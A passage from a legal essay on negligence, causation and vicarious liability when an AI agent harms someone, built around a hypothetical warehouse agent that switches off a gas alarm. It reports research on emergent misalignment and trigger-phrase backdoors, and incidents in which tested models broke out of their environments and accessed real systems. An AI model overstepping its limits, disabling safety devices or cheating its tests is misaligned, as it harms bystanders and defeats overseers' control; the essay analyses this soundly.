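Some of that knowledge is recent. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 examples of a narrow task. In each example, a user asked for help with code, and the reply contained a security flaw without mentioning it. When the researchers then asked the model eight selected questions unrelated to programming, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, including some saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The later version of the paper, which *Nature* published in January 2026, gives rates as high as 50 percent for some models.

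When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write it but did not become hostile in general, so flawed code alone did not cause the hostility. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to write flawed code only when a request contained a trigger phrase. The hostile answers appeared only with the phrase, so a tester who did not know it would have found nothing wrong.

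Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. The date of release would therefore matter to a court following *Roe*. A developer that released a model in 2024 could say that hardly anyone knew narrow training could have such broad effects, but one releasing a model in late 2026 could not, because the objective standard holds it to what a reasonable member of its profession would have read.

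Researchers have also begun to ask where the misbehaviour will appear. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it affects a broad range of questions, but some much more than others. The way a model processed a question internally before the narrow training helped to predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. This is an early result, but if such methods improve, developers will find it harder to claim that they could not have anticipated the misbehaviour. The same researchers tried different training schedules and found no strong case of one that taught the narrow task as well with less misbehaviour, so a developer who foresees the problem may still have no remedy for it.

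Betley and colleagues trained their models on deliberately bad examples and measured what the models wrote, whereas the warehouse agent had ordinary training and did something physical. The experiments show that training for one purpose can change behaviour in unrelated situations, but not that an agent rewarded for shipping goods will switch off alarms.

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in its own computer security tests. The instructions told the models that they had no internet connection, but a configuration mistake gave them one, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic identified two faults in the models' behaviour, a tendency to discount evidence that their surroundings were real and a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The second fairly describes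 an agent that silences an alarm to keep goods moving.

Neither fault was new. Anthropic had described milder forms in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, and concluded that the incidents did not represent a new kind of misalignment. This makes it hard for a developer to plead ignorance, because the position resembles that in *Hughes*, where a known source of danger produced a worse accident than anyone expected. Other companies could hardly claim not to have heard of a fault that a competitor had described in public.

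Some of Anthropic's other findings would help a developer's defence. Anthropic did not anticipate the incidents in its testing before release, because it had never tried a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. The company expects other gaps to remain and describes designing tests that represent real use as an open research problem. It also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack anything.

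Anthropic then recreated some of these conditions in simulation. In a version of the security exercise, the model from the incident that most concerned the company took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, while two newer models did so in 31 and 33 percent. Anthropic cautions that these rates are probably inflated, because an automated tester was trying to provoke the behaviour. The tendency also appeared in other kinds of programming work, where the older model tried to get past the limits of its test environment in 59 percent of runs and the two newer models did so in 15 and 0 percent. Anthropic suspects, but has not confirmed, that the models differ mainly because some training tasks had rewarded models for cheating. If so, the developer's training choices affect how often its systems behave this way.

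Legislators have also recognised this kind of risk. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, notes that recent statutes in California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety protocols against it. The statutory definitions cover a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious crime if done by a person. Silencing one alarm is far less serious, but after such laws a court is unlikely to accept that no one could have foreseen an AI agent causing harm by acting independently.

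In the warehouse example, the most direct evidence of foreseeability is the test itself. Engineers would not have a standard test for agents that disable safety devices unless they expected some agents to do so. The careless case is therefore fairly easy, because the developer ignored a precaution that its industry had adopted against this behaviour. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat such a failure as strong evidence of negligence. This developer cannot defend itself by claiming the lack of foresight on which the fourth premise of the gap argument relies.

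The developer in the careful case also knew about this kind of behaviour, since it ran the same test, so it cannot plausibly say the danger was unimaginable. Its defence has to be that it looked for the danger with every tool available, found no sign of it, and was reasonable to go ahead.

### Whether release can itself be careless

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, thinks that this defence would usually succeed and that negligence law is therefore inadequate. In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a manuscript dated July 2026, he argues that courts in negligence cases ask whether the defendant should have taken some further precaution, not whether it should have engaged in the dangerous activity at all. When harm comes from emergent behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, he says, a court has no omitted precaution to point to, and negligence doctrine "has no purchase".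 He proposes strict liability, and in *Your AI Breaks It?* he compares the developers of the most advanced AI to people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger.

Many precautions work without anyone predicting the system's behaviour, although Weil assumes that they cannot. Anthropic, for example, believes that none of its incidents would have happened if it had isolated the tests from the internet as intended. Without knowing what the agent would do, the developer could have advised its customers to keep gas alarms on a separate system that the agent could not reach, or to require a person's approval before the agent changed any safety setting. The warehouse distributor followed the developer's instructions exactly, but they did not mention the alarm. If reasonable developers gave such advice, the developer was careless even though it ran every test.

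The careful case tests Weil's claim properly only if it rules out such measures. Suppose that the cold store ran its alarm and its cooling through a single control panel, that the agent could not manage the temperature without access to that panel, and that requiring approval for each change would have made the agent useless. Suppose also that the developer had considered all this, and that a reasonable developer would have done nothing further to make the agent safer. On Weil's view, the driver then has no claim in negligence.

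Ramakrishnan disagrees because the developer still chose to release the agent despite the remaining risk. Economists might call this a decision about how much of an activity to undertake, but he thinks it is at least as natural to call it a failure to take care in releasing models. He adds that the label does not matter much, since courts can find a defendant negligent for doing something that nobody can do without unreasonable risk to others.

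One of Ramakrishnan's authorities is *Bolton v Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball while standing in the road outside her house. Lord Reid said that if cricket could not be played on a ground without creating a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all." This contradicts the idea that negligence concerns only additional precautions. But the cricket club won, because batsmen had hit a ball into that road only about six times in thirty years and the Lords thought the chance of injury so small that a reasonable club could disregard it. The decision supports Ramakrishnan's principle and also shows how a careful developer might avoid liability under it.

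In 1966 Lord Reid gave the Privy Council's judgment in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, a claim by the owners of two ships damaged in the Sydney Harbour fire. In the earlier case, the wharf owners had little reason to prove that a fire was foreseeable, because they had been doing the welding. The shipowners did not have this problem, and the judge found that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a slight possibility of fire. The Privy Council held the defendants liable. A reasonable person may disregard a small risk for a good reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it, but the defendants had no good reason to discharge oil into the harbour. The developer in the careful case does have a reason, since its agent does useful work that would otherwise cost more.

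Ramakrishnan also cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania considered a claim about a diet drug. The court said that a manufacturer's duty of care ranges from warning about a danger, to warning more strongly, to taking the product off the market. A company can be negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or ought to know, is "too harmful to be used by anyone." This is a better precedent for AI than the cricket case, because it concerns a company deciding whether to release a product whose risks it cannot remove. However, the threshold is high, and an agent that runs thousands of warehouses without trouble falls far short of it.

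How courts would use these precedents depends partly on social attitudes. Ramakrishnan concedes that judges sometimes refuse to let a jury consider whether a defendant should have engaged in an activity at all. A motorist who takes a longer route to enjoy the view adds to the danger on the roads, but hardly any judge would call that negligent, because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving. Ramakrishnan sees no similar acceptance of releasing an AI system that might do something dangerous and unpredictable. He also notes that jury instructions are broad. California jurors must decide what a reasonably careful person would have done, and their instructions don't distinguish between how carefully people act and whether they should act at all. He thinks a developer that defended itself by saying it could not reduce a serious risk would invite punitive damages.

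That may be right for serious risks, but the driver's case depends on how large the remaining risk was. If the agent injures one person every five years across 2,000 warehouses, the chance of an injury at any particular warehouse is about one in 10,000 a year. A court would probably side with the developer, as the Lords sided with the cricket club. The clean test record is also compatible with a rate ten times higher, or about two injuries a year, and the outcome would then be less certain. If the developer had sent the agent into workplaces quite unlike any it had simulated, it would have had little idea how large the risk was, and its decision would look more like Decina's.

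The two figures, one in 10,000 and one every five years, describe the same danger, and a theory of tort has to decide which to use. Corrective justice concerns what one party did to another, which suggests counting the risk to people in the driver's position rather than the total across all warehouses. On that measure, a developer does not wrong the driver more by having more customers. Yet a developer that expects a certain number of injuries a year and releases the agent anyway knows more than the cricket club did, and it seems odd that spreading the danger among thousands of strangers should make the developer less blameworthy.

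In *The Idea of Private Law* (1995), Weinrib gives his own reasons for preferring Lord Reid's approach in *Bolton*. Lord Reid considered the likelihood and seriousness of the injury but refused to consider how hard it would have been for the club to prevent it. For Weinrib, the trouble or expense of a precaution concerns only the defendant, so it cannot be a reason for the plaintiff to accept a substantial risk. Under this rule, releasing the agent was a wrong if the remaining risk to the driver was substantial, no matter how useful the agent was to warehouses and even if it could not have been made safer. Ramakrishnan, by contrast, prefers negligence to strict liability partly because he wants courts to consider the benefits that AI brings to people other than its developer.

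Ramakrishnan's view of what negligence can cover is stronger than Weil's. A developer who could not have made a system safer may still have been careless to release it, and a court can consider that question under the ordinary idea of reasonable care. But Weil's worry still applies where the remaining risk is small enough for a reasonable developer to accept. Release is not careless then, even though someone will occasionally be hurt. If the careful case is of that sort, the developer did nothing wrong in releasing the agent, and the driver cannot recover by proving the developer's own fault.

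### What developers plead in court

Ramakrishnan supports his position with evidence from litigation. He found no case in which an AI developer answered a claim about its model's dangerously misaligned behaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented the behaviour. In each case, the company said it had taken reasonable precautions.

His main example is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the family of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide, filed in San Francisco in August 2025. The family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him. They plead strict liability for a defective product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports their argument that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. They also allege fault that resembles the careless case. They say that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought forward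 the launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google release by one day and overruled staff who wanted more time for testing, and that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week.

OpenAI's answer, filed that November, describes something much closer to the careful case. The company says that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including on users' mental health, that the model passed, and that it built in safeguards. PC Gamer reported that OpenAI attributes the harm at least partly to Raine's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. The lack of foresight it pleads therefore concerns what the user did, not how the model behaved. OpenAI argues that Raine broke its terms of use and got around its safety filters, and that the model directed him to sources of help more than 100 times, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The family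 disputes this account.

These pleadings are only modest evidence for Ramakrishnan's view. A company that believes it tested well will naturally say so, and claiming that its own product was unpredictable would frighten customers whether or not it was a good legal defence. The suits so far also mostly concern conversations with chatbots. A developer whose agent had injured a stranger in a warehouse might have less to lose by arguing that nobody could have foreseen the injury.

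There is no verdict yet on either side's account. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI (The National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, the families will have to prove negligence, and much will depend on how good OpenAI's testing was.

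## Whether the system's behaviour breaks the link to the developer

Proving that the developer was careless is not enough to win the driver's case. Corrective justice makes wrongdoers repair only the losses that were their own doing. Because the agent switched off the alarm without anyone asking it to, the developer's lawyers will argue that the agent, not their client, caused the injury. This argument relies on the old doctrine of the intervening act, under which a later event can end an earlier wrongdoer's responsibility even though the injury would not have happened without the earlier wrong.

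### When someone else's act comes in between

The best-known explanation of the doctrine is *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. It starts from everyday judgments. If a man throws a lighted cigarette into the bracken beside a forest, and a light breeze fans the flames until the forest burns down, most people would say that he caused the forest fire. Suppose instead that the flames were dying when a stranger deliberately poured petrol on them. Most people would then say that the stranger caused the forest fire, although in both cases the forest would have survived without the cigarette.

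For Hart and Honoré, the difference is that the stranger's act was free, deliberate and informed. They called such an act "a barrier and a goal" in tracing causes, meaning that we trace a fire back to it but not through it to whoever acted earlier. In the second edition (1985) they defended this way of thinking as important to people's sense of themselves as separate persons whose characters show in what they do. If the smoker had to answer for the stranger's decision, the decision would no longer belong fully to the stranger.

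An act that lacks these features does not break the chain, even if a human being performs it. In *Scott v Shepherd* (1773), Shepherd threw a lighted firework into a crowded market house. Two stallholders in turn threw it away from themselves and their goods, and it exploded in Scott's face and destroyed one of his eyes. Shepherd was liable, because the Chief Justice did not regard the stallholders as "free agents", since they had acted to protect themselves. In *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), a driver left a horse-drawn van unattended in a busy London street, a boy threw a stone, and the horses bolted. A policeman was hurt stopping them, and the van's owners had to pay. The boy's mischief and the horses' panic did not excuse them, because a careful driver would have guarded against both.

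The warehouse agent is in the same position as the horses. The gap argument depends on the agent having no will and therefore being unable to do wrong. But without a will, the agent also cannot make the free choice that would break the link to the developer, so the developer loses that defence.

A developer might answer that its agent is much more like the stranger with the petrol than a horse is. The agent planned its steps, and the developer might even be able to show from its logs that it had correctly identified what the alarm was for. If "deliberate" and "informed" only describe how a system processes information, the agent's act may satisfy the words of the test, but it would not satisfy the reason for it. Responsibility stops at the stranger because he can bear it, whereas the agent has no character to express, owes no duties and has nothing to pay with. If a court accepted that responsibility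 could stop at the agent, it would be hard to keep denying that the agent could do wrong. The developer's argument depends on treating the agent as a responsible actor at one step and as a mere mechanism at another.

A fully free intervening act does not always relieve the defendant of liability. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief stole jewellery. The decorator was liable because the point of locking the door was to keep thieves out. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 decision in which the Supreme Court of Florida applied similar reasoning to a laboratory holding anthrax, which owes a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. The developer can hardly plead that its agent disabled a safety device, because the test it skipped was meant to find out whether the agent would do that.

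### Whether the agent's behaviour is like the weather

If the agent is not a person, the developer can instead compare its behaviour to a natural event, the comparison that worried Huberman. But natural events do not usually break the causal chain either. The breeze that fanned the cigarette fire did not excuse the smoker. Hart and Honoré made an exception for coincidences, as when an attacker knocks a man down and a tree happens to fall on him at that moment and kill him. The attacker caused the bruises but not the death, because the tree would have fallen anyway.

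The developer's training gave the agent its tendency to remove obstacles, the developer's release put it in the warehouse, and jumpy sensors are ordinary in warehouses, so the agent's behaviour was not a coincidence of that kind. This also answers the lawyer who blames the sensor instead of the missing test, since the test would have simulated such interruptions.

Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, compares harm from AI to a brick falling from a building onto a pedestrian. The causes may include gravity, a flaw in the building, the pedestrian's choice of route and someone's malice, but gravity's role does not settle whether the builder is responsible. Kim therefore prefers to say that AI mediates harm rather than causes it.

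The comparison with weather does hold in one respect. Showing that the agent's act did not break the causal link lets the driver trace the injury back to the developer, but it does not show that the developer did anything wrong. Someone who lights a bonfire with every reasonable precaution causes the damage if the fire spreads, but has not been careless. Likewise, in the careful case, releasing the agent led to the driver's injury, but the developer was not at fault for releasing it.

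### California's rule against blaming the AI

California has put part of this reasoning into a statute. Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which the California Legislature added through *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), bars any defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from pleading that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, a note by the law firm Baker Botts.

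When California legislators moved to bar the defence that an AI system had caused harm autonomously, hardly anyone had tried it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft of the bill, found no defendant who had succeeded with it and took its example from Canada. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

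The harder question was what else the bill would exclude. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) quotes another committee's view that the bill sought to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that removing arguments about foreseeability would come close to strict liability. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records that senators amended the bill on 2 September to clarify which defences and evidence remained. The final section lets defendants raise any other affirmative defence, present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and show that someone else was at fault.

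So a developer in California cannot defend itself merely by arguing that the agent acted alone. It can still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected such behaviour, that the missing test would have made no difference, or that the warehouse was to blame. The driver has to prove every element of negligence, and a developer that took reasonable care has a full defence.

The boundary may be awkward to apply. If an engineer testifies that the behaviour emerged in training and that nobody could have predicted it, the testimony is admissible on foreseeability, but the developer's lawyers may not use it to argue that the AI system caused the injury by itself. A judge would probably have to explain the distinction to the jury. In Hart and Honoré's terms, the statute forbids a defendant to present an AI system as an intervening actor. A court that followed their reasoning would have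 rejected that defence even without the statute.

### Whether the missing test made the difference

The driver must also show that the injury resulted from the careless part of the developer's conduct, which was releasing the agent untested. Showing that the release caused the accident is easy, since without the agent nothing would have switched off the alarm, but it is not enough because releasing an agent is not in itself careless. Ramakrishnan uses the scholars' term "tortious-aspect causation" for this requirement.

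In the English case *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), the plaintiff failed to show that a doctor's negligence had caused a death. In 1966 three night watchmen who had been vomiting since drinking some tea went to a London hospital, where the doctor on duty sent them home without examining them. One died a few hours later from arsenic in the tea. The judge found that the doctor had been negligent but rejected the claim because the man would have died before anyone could have given him the antidote. Corrective justice supports that outcome because the doctor wronged the watchman by turning him away, but that wrong did not cause his death.

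Weil argues that a plaintiff who proves that a developer should have tested more must also prove that more testing would have prevented the injury. This may be impossible to show, because nobody can follow the reasons for a model's behaviour through its weights. He takes this as another argument for strict liability.

In the careless case the driver has to establish what would have happened if the developer had run the missing test. The example grants that the agent would have disabled the device in the simulated workplace and that the engineers would have noticed. The driver must still show that the developer would then have acted, such as by retraining the agent, restricting its access or warning customers, and that this would have kept the alarm on. Suppose that a jury thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the developer would have acted and, if it had, an 80 percent chance that its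 action would have worked. The missing test then probably caused the injury, with a likelihood of 72 percent. If both figures are 70 percent, the likelihood falls to 49 percent and the driver recovers nothing.

A developer might try to lower the first figure by testifying that it was in such a hurry that it would have released the agent whatever the test showed. The House of Lords considered a similar argument in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), where a doctor had failed to come to a sick child and said that she would not have given the necessary treatment even if she had come. Lord Browne-Wilkinson accepted that defendants cannot escape liability by saying that they would have committed a further breach of duty. The defence succeeded because responsible experts thought that withholding the treatment would have been proper. Releasing an agent after watching it disable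 a safety device would be a worse wrong than not testing it, so a court would ask what the developer ought to have done with the result.

That leaves doubt about whether the remedy would have worked, and courts have often helped plaintiffs on this point. In *Zuchowicz v United States* (1998), a navy hospital mistakenly told a woman to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. The evidence linked the disease to the drug, but it was harder to show that the excess caused it and that the normal dose would have been harmless. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that doctors are careful about doses because overdoses make such illnesses more likely. When carelessness increases the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it.

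The agent corresponds to the drug and the missing test to the overdose. Skipping the test was careless because it raised the chance that an agent would go into service and disable safety devices, which then happened. The developer could still bring evidence that retraining would have failed. Ramakrishnan thinks Weil has overlooked how readily courts relax the rules in this way, though he concedes that Calabresi's version may be unusually favourable to plaintiffs.

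The inference that carelessness caused the harm depends on how much the carelessness raised the risk. If untested agents disable alarms 1.5 times as often as tested ones, two in every three of the resulting accidents would have happened anyway, and a developer that pays for all of them is mostly paying for harm its carelessness did not cause. Carelessness is the more likely explanation only if it more than doubles the risk. Skipping a test that reliably catches the behaviour far more than doubles the risk, but skipping one that catches it only now and then does not.

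*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), which Ramakrishnan also cites, gives a reason for helping the driver that does not depend on these odds. A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool in California, and nobody saw how. The motel had no lifeguard and had not put up the warning sign that the law required in place of one. The state's supreme court made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. Similarly, the test that the developer skipped would have produced the evidence that the driver now lacks. It seems fair for the developer, rather than the driver, to bear the doubt that the developer created. This argument is based on what one party did to the other, not on deterrence.

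Many companies had sold the same drug, DES, to pregnant women, and some of their daughters developed cancer years later but could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed the daughters to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each maker would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it could show that it had not made the pills in question.

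Suppose a company had a tenth of the market and 1,000 women each lost $1 million. The company would pay each of them $100,000, or $100 million in all, which is about what the hundred or so women injured by its own pills lost. But some 900 of the women it paid would be women it never harmed. That is hard to describe as one wrongdoer repairing the wrong it did to one victim, and easier to justify as a way of making each company bear the cost of its product.

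The driver knows whose agent ran the warehouse and does not need *Sindell*. The victim of a cyberattack who could not tell which company's model the attacker had used might want to rely on it. But the makers of DES all sold the same drug, whereas AI models differ in how they behave and in how carefully their developers tested them, so market share is weak evidence of which model did the damage.

### Inferring carelessness from the accident

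In the example so far, the driver knows that the developer skipped a test. In practice an injured person may know only that the agent did something appalling, while the developer holds the records that would explain why. Courts faced a simpler version of this problem in *Byrne v Boadle* (1863). A barrel of flour fell from the upper window of a Liverpool warehouse onto a man in the street, who could not say what anyone inside had done wrong. The judges held that he did not have to, because barrels do not fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless. Lawyers call this principle res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself").

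Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for AI. If a plaintiff shows that a model has clearly malfunctioned, the case should go to the jury, which may find the developer careless without further evidence. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care. He suggests that courts could define a malfunction either as behaviour that would be a serious wrong, such as a crime, if a person did it, or as behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety held by users or third parties. Switching off a gas alarm that protects visitors fits at least the second definition.

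He has practical reasons for the rule. Hardly anyone outside the leading companies understands their models well enough to testify about them, and many of those who do have worked for the companies, hold shares in them or depend on them for access. A plaintiff who would eventually win may settle for little money or never sue.

Whether a malfunction is good evidence of carelessness depends on how well careful developers can prevent it. Suppose that one developer in five is careless and that careless developers' agents are ten times as likely to disable an alarm. About 71 percent of the agents that disable an alarm will then come from careless developers. If carelessness only doubles the likelihood, the proportion drops to a third, and a jury that inferred carelessness would usually be wrong. People have known for centuries how to keep barrels from falling out of warehouses. If AI systems misbehave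 in ways that known tests often miss, as the argument for a liability gap supposes, an accident is much weaker evidence against the developer than a falling barrel is against a flour dealer.

It is therefore fair to ask whether the rule would do justice or only put pressure on developers. Ramakrishnan, whose article is mostly about preventing harm, defends the rule on grounds of justice. Deterrence partly counts against the rule, because plaintiffs who must prove carelessness have to dig up and publicise a company's failings, and the publicity may deter companies more than damages do. He replies that a plaintiff who very probably has a good claim should not have to bear the expense of proving carelessness for everyone else's benefit. He adds that plaintiffs will look for the evidence anyway, since proof of bad conduct increases damages, and notes that the family in the *Raine* case alleged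 a rushed launch in detail.

His reply works as long as the claim is very probably valid. A rule that helps people prove wrongs they have suffered serves corrective justice, even if it occasionally makes an innocent developer pay, because any standard of proof produces some errors. If most malfunctions occur in systems built by careful developers, the same rule would mainly transfer losses to companies that have wronged nobody, and its supporters would need another justification for it.

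The version that only lets the case reach the jury suits the warehouse better than the one that shifts the burden of proof. In the careless case, the driver would not have to discover the missing test. In the careful case, the developer could present its 3,000 clean runs, and the jury could believe it. If the burden shifted, a careful developer with poor records might lose. That may still be fair, because developers can easily keep a record of their tests and a visiting driver cannot reconstruct one, but the developer would then be liable because of its poor records.

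### When several people had a hand in it

The warehouse example is simple because the distributor did everything the developer advised. Real systems involve more parties. A software firm might buy the developer's model and fine-tune it for warehouses, rewarding it for shipping speed. The distributor might install it carelessly, and a night manager might notice that the alarm was off and do nothing. Each could then blame the others.

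Kim thinks the real difficulty with AI is that human control over it is dispersed among many people, each of whom made choices about data, design, testing and use. She found the European Commission's reports on AI liability full of talk of "autonomous" and "unpredictable" systems, which she thinks hides the fact that people still have this control. In her view, once officials believe that control has vanished, they underestimate what people can do to prevent harm, and courts may fail to hold anyone liable for it, which is the "black hole" in her title.

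The technical part of her case has aged badly. She argues that current systems are deterministic, giving the same output whenever all the conditions are the same, and that they cannot violate their constraints. A model cannot depart from the mathematics of its training, but it can act against its makers' wishes, as Anthropic's models did when they broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Nor does determinism let people foresee what a system will do, just as gamblers can't reliably predict a roulette wheel even though it obeys the laws of physics. Her legal conclusion still holds, because it requires only that the human choices made a difference, and the choices of those who trained the system and put it to work still make a difference when it behaves unexpectedly.

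Courts have long dealt with injuries that have several causes. If the developer and the software firm each skipped a test that would have exposed the behaviour, the accident would not have happened without both failures, and each wronged the driver. A jury might put 60 percent of the fault on the developer, 30 percent on the firm and 10 percent on the distributor, dividing the $2 million into $1.2 million, $600,000 and $200,000. But in California the driver could collect the whole amount from any of them, because defendants there are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills and lost earnings. The developer, not the driver, therefore bears the risk that the software firm goes bankrupt. This rule fits corrective justice, since the developer's wrong was a cause of the whole injury, not just 60 percent of it.

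The usual test breaks down when each failure would have been enough without the other. Suppose the developer's training had already given the agent the tendency to disable alarms, and the firm's fine-tuning would have produced it anyway. Each can then truthfully say that the driver would have been hurt without its contribution, and if a court accepts both arguments, nobody caused the injury. Kim points to an alternative developed by legal theorists, which counts something as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. The developer's training and the firm's fine-tuning both qualify, because either would have been enough together with the leak and the jumpy sensor. She also mentions proportional liability, under which a defendant pays according to the probability that it caused the loss. The driver with a 49 percent case would receive $980,000 instead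 of nothing.

The doctrine of the intervening act applies again wherever a person's conduct forms part of the chain between the developer and the harm. If the night manager merely failed to turn the alarm back on, the manager was careless but did not deliberately let someone breathe ammonia, so the developer would remain liable along with the manager's employer. If the manager had told the agent to silence the alarm, knowing that a pipe was leaking, that would be a deliberate intervening act, and the developer would probably escape liability unless it had a duty to guard against such misuse.

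Kim makes a related distinction between systems that advise and systems that act. She would count a patient's decision to follow a medical app's recommendation as the patient's own contribution to any injury. When software acts on its own predictions, as in automated driving, nobody makes such a decision, and the safeguards have to be built into the product. The warehouse agent also acts on its own predictions, so the driver's lawyers would mainly pursue those who designed it and set it up.

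Dispersed control can still leave a victim without a wrongdoer. Suppose the developer tested its general model thoroughly, the software firm checked that its version moved goods efficiently, and the distributor followed the instructions, but nobody tried the fine-tuned agent with a safety device. Each might say that somebody else was responsible for that test. Who was responsible depends on what each could reasonably expect of the others. If a developer knows that customers will retrain its model, and that retraining can undo what its own tests showed, it should at least tell them to test again. A firm that sells the retrained agent as fit for warehouses should test it without being told. Kim would hold both the developer and the firm to the standard of professionals, who must know the state of their field, and would require them to document training and operation so that a court can work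 out whose omission mattered.

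## Treating the system's conduct as the developer's

In the careful case, the driver may find that no company was careless. If a human night manager had switched off the alarm, the manager's employer would have been liable even if it had chosen, trained and supervised the manager well. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, and several writers want courts to extend it to AI systems. That would avoid the third premise of the gap argument, that a system cannot do wrong.

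### Why a blameless employer pays

To recover from the manager's employer, the driver would have to show that the manager was an employee and committed a tort in the course of employment. The tort is easy to show, because silencing a gas alarm without checking for gas is careless. The requirement that the manager be an employee excludes independent contractors. Courts look at who controls the work, who owns the equipment and who bears the profit or loss, so the warehouse would not normally be liable for a visiting plumber with a van and other clients. The requirement that the tort happen in the course of employment excludes what judges call a frolic, such as a delivery driver borrowing the van for a weekend at the seaside. A delivery driver who hits a cyclist while taking a longer route to avoid traffic is still at work.

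Employees also do things at work that no employer would want. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v United States* (1968), a sailor came back drunk from shore leave to a Coast Guard ship in a floating dry dock. He turned some wheels on the dock wall for no apparent reason, and the ship fell against the dock and damaged it. His act did not benefit the Coast Guard, but a federal appeals court found the government liable because sailors regularly crossed the dock after drinking, which made such damage a characteristic risk of running ships. The government would not have been liable if he had caused an accident in the street on his way back.

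Judge Henry Friendly doubted that liability would do much to prevent such accidents. The dock's owner could have locked the valves, and might have done so sooner if it had to bear the losses. He instead based the decision on a "deeply rooted sentiment" that a business cannot justly disclaim responsibility for accidents characteristic of its activities.

The Supreme Court of Canada took up this idea in *Bazley v Curry* (1999). A charity that ran homes for troubled children had checked a man's background before hiring him and found nothing against him. He sexually abused children in his care. The charity had to pay because the job gave him a parent's intimacy and authority over the children, which greatly increased the risk of abuse. In a companion case, the court did not make a youth club pay for similar crimes by its programme director. The club's activities took place in groups, with volunteers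 present, and the director had to entice the children to his home to abuse them.

Neither the Coast Guard nor the charity had to be careless for these rules to apply, which is puzzling if tort law makes wrongdoers repair their own wrongs. One response is that vicarious liability exists for practical reasons unrelated to any wrongdoing by the employer. Employers usually have more money than their employees, they can buy insurance and spread its cost among customers, and the prospect of paying makes them supervise their staff. But Huberman points out that courts refuse to impose vicarious liability on an employer with no real connection to the tort, even when doing so would serve these goals. The government, for example, could have paid for an accident in the street as easily as for the damage to the dry dock.

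Weinrib brings the employer's liability within corrective justice by treating employer and employee as a single legal actor, with the employer acting through the employee, so that the employee's tort is the employer's own. But employers can often recover from the employee what they have paid. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked with him. The company paid the father, and the House of Lords allowed it to reclaim the money from the son. It is hard to see why the company could do this if it was itself the wrongdoer.

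Huberman prefers to say that the employee commits the tort, but that as far as the victim is concerned the act is also the employer's, because the two were engaged in a common pursuit. He borrows a comparison with a sports team, whose members say "we" about a match even if they did not play in it. But a player on the bench does not usually owe compensation for a teammate's foul, so the common pursuit cannot be the whole explanation. A better explanation is that the employer chose to pursue its own purposes through other people, so it cannot fairly disown their acts when someone is injured as a result.

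### An agent that is not a person

That reasoning seems to apply to a company that puts an AI agent to work, and Huberman's 2021 article adapts each of the three requirements to this case. To decide whether the machine has committed a tort, a court would compare its outward behaviour with what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation. If a self-driving car misses a stop sign and hits a pedestrian, the court would ask whether a reasonable driver would have seen the sign, and nobody would have to search the car's software for a defect.

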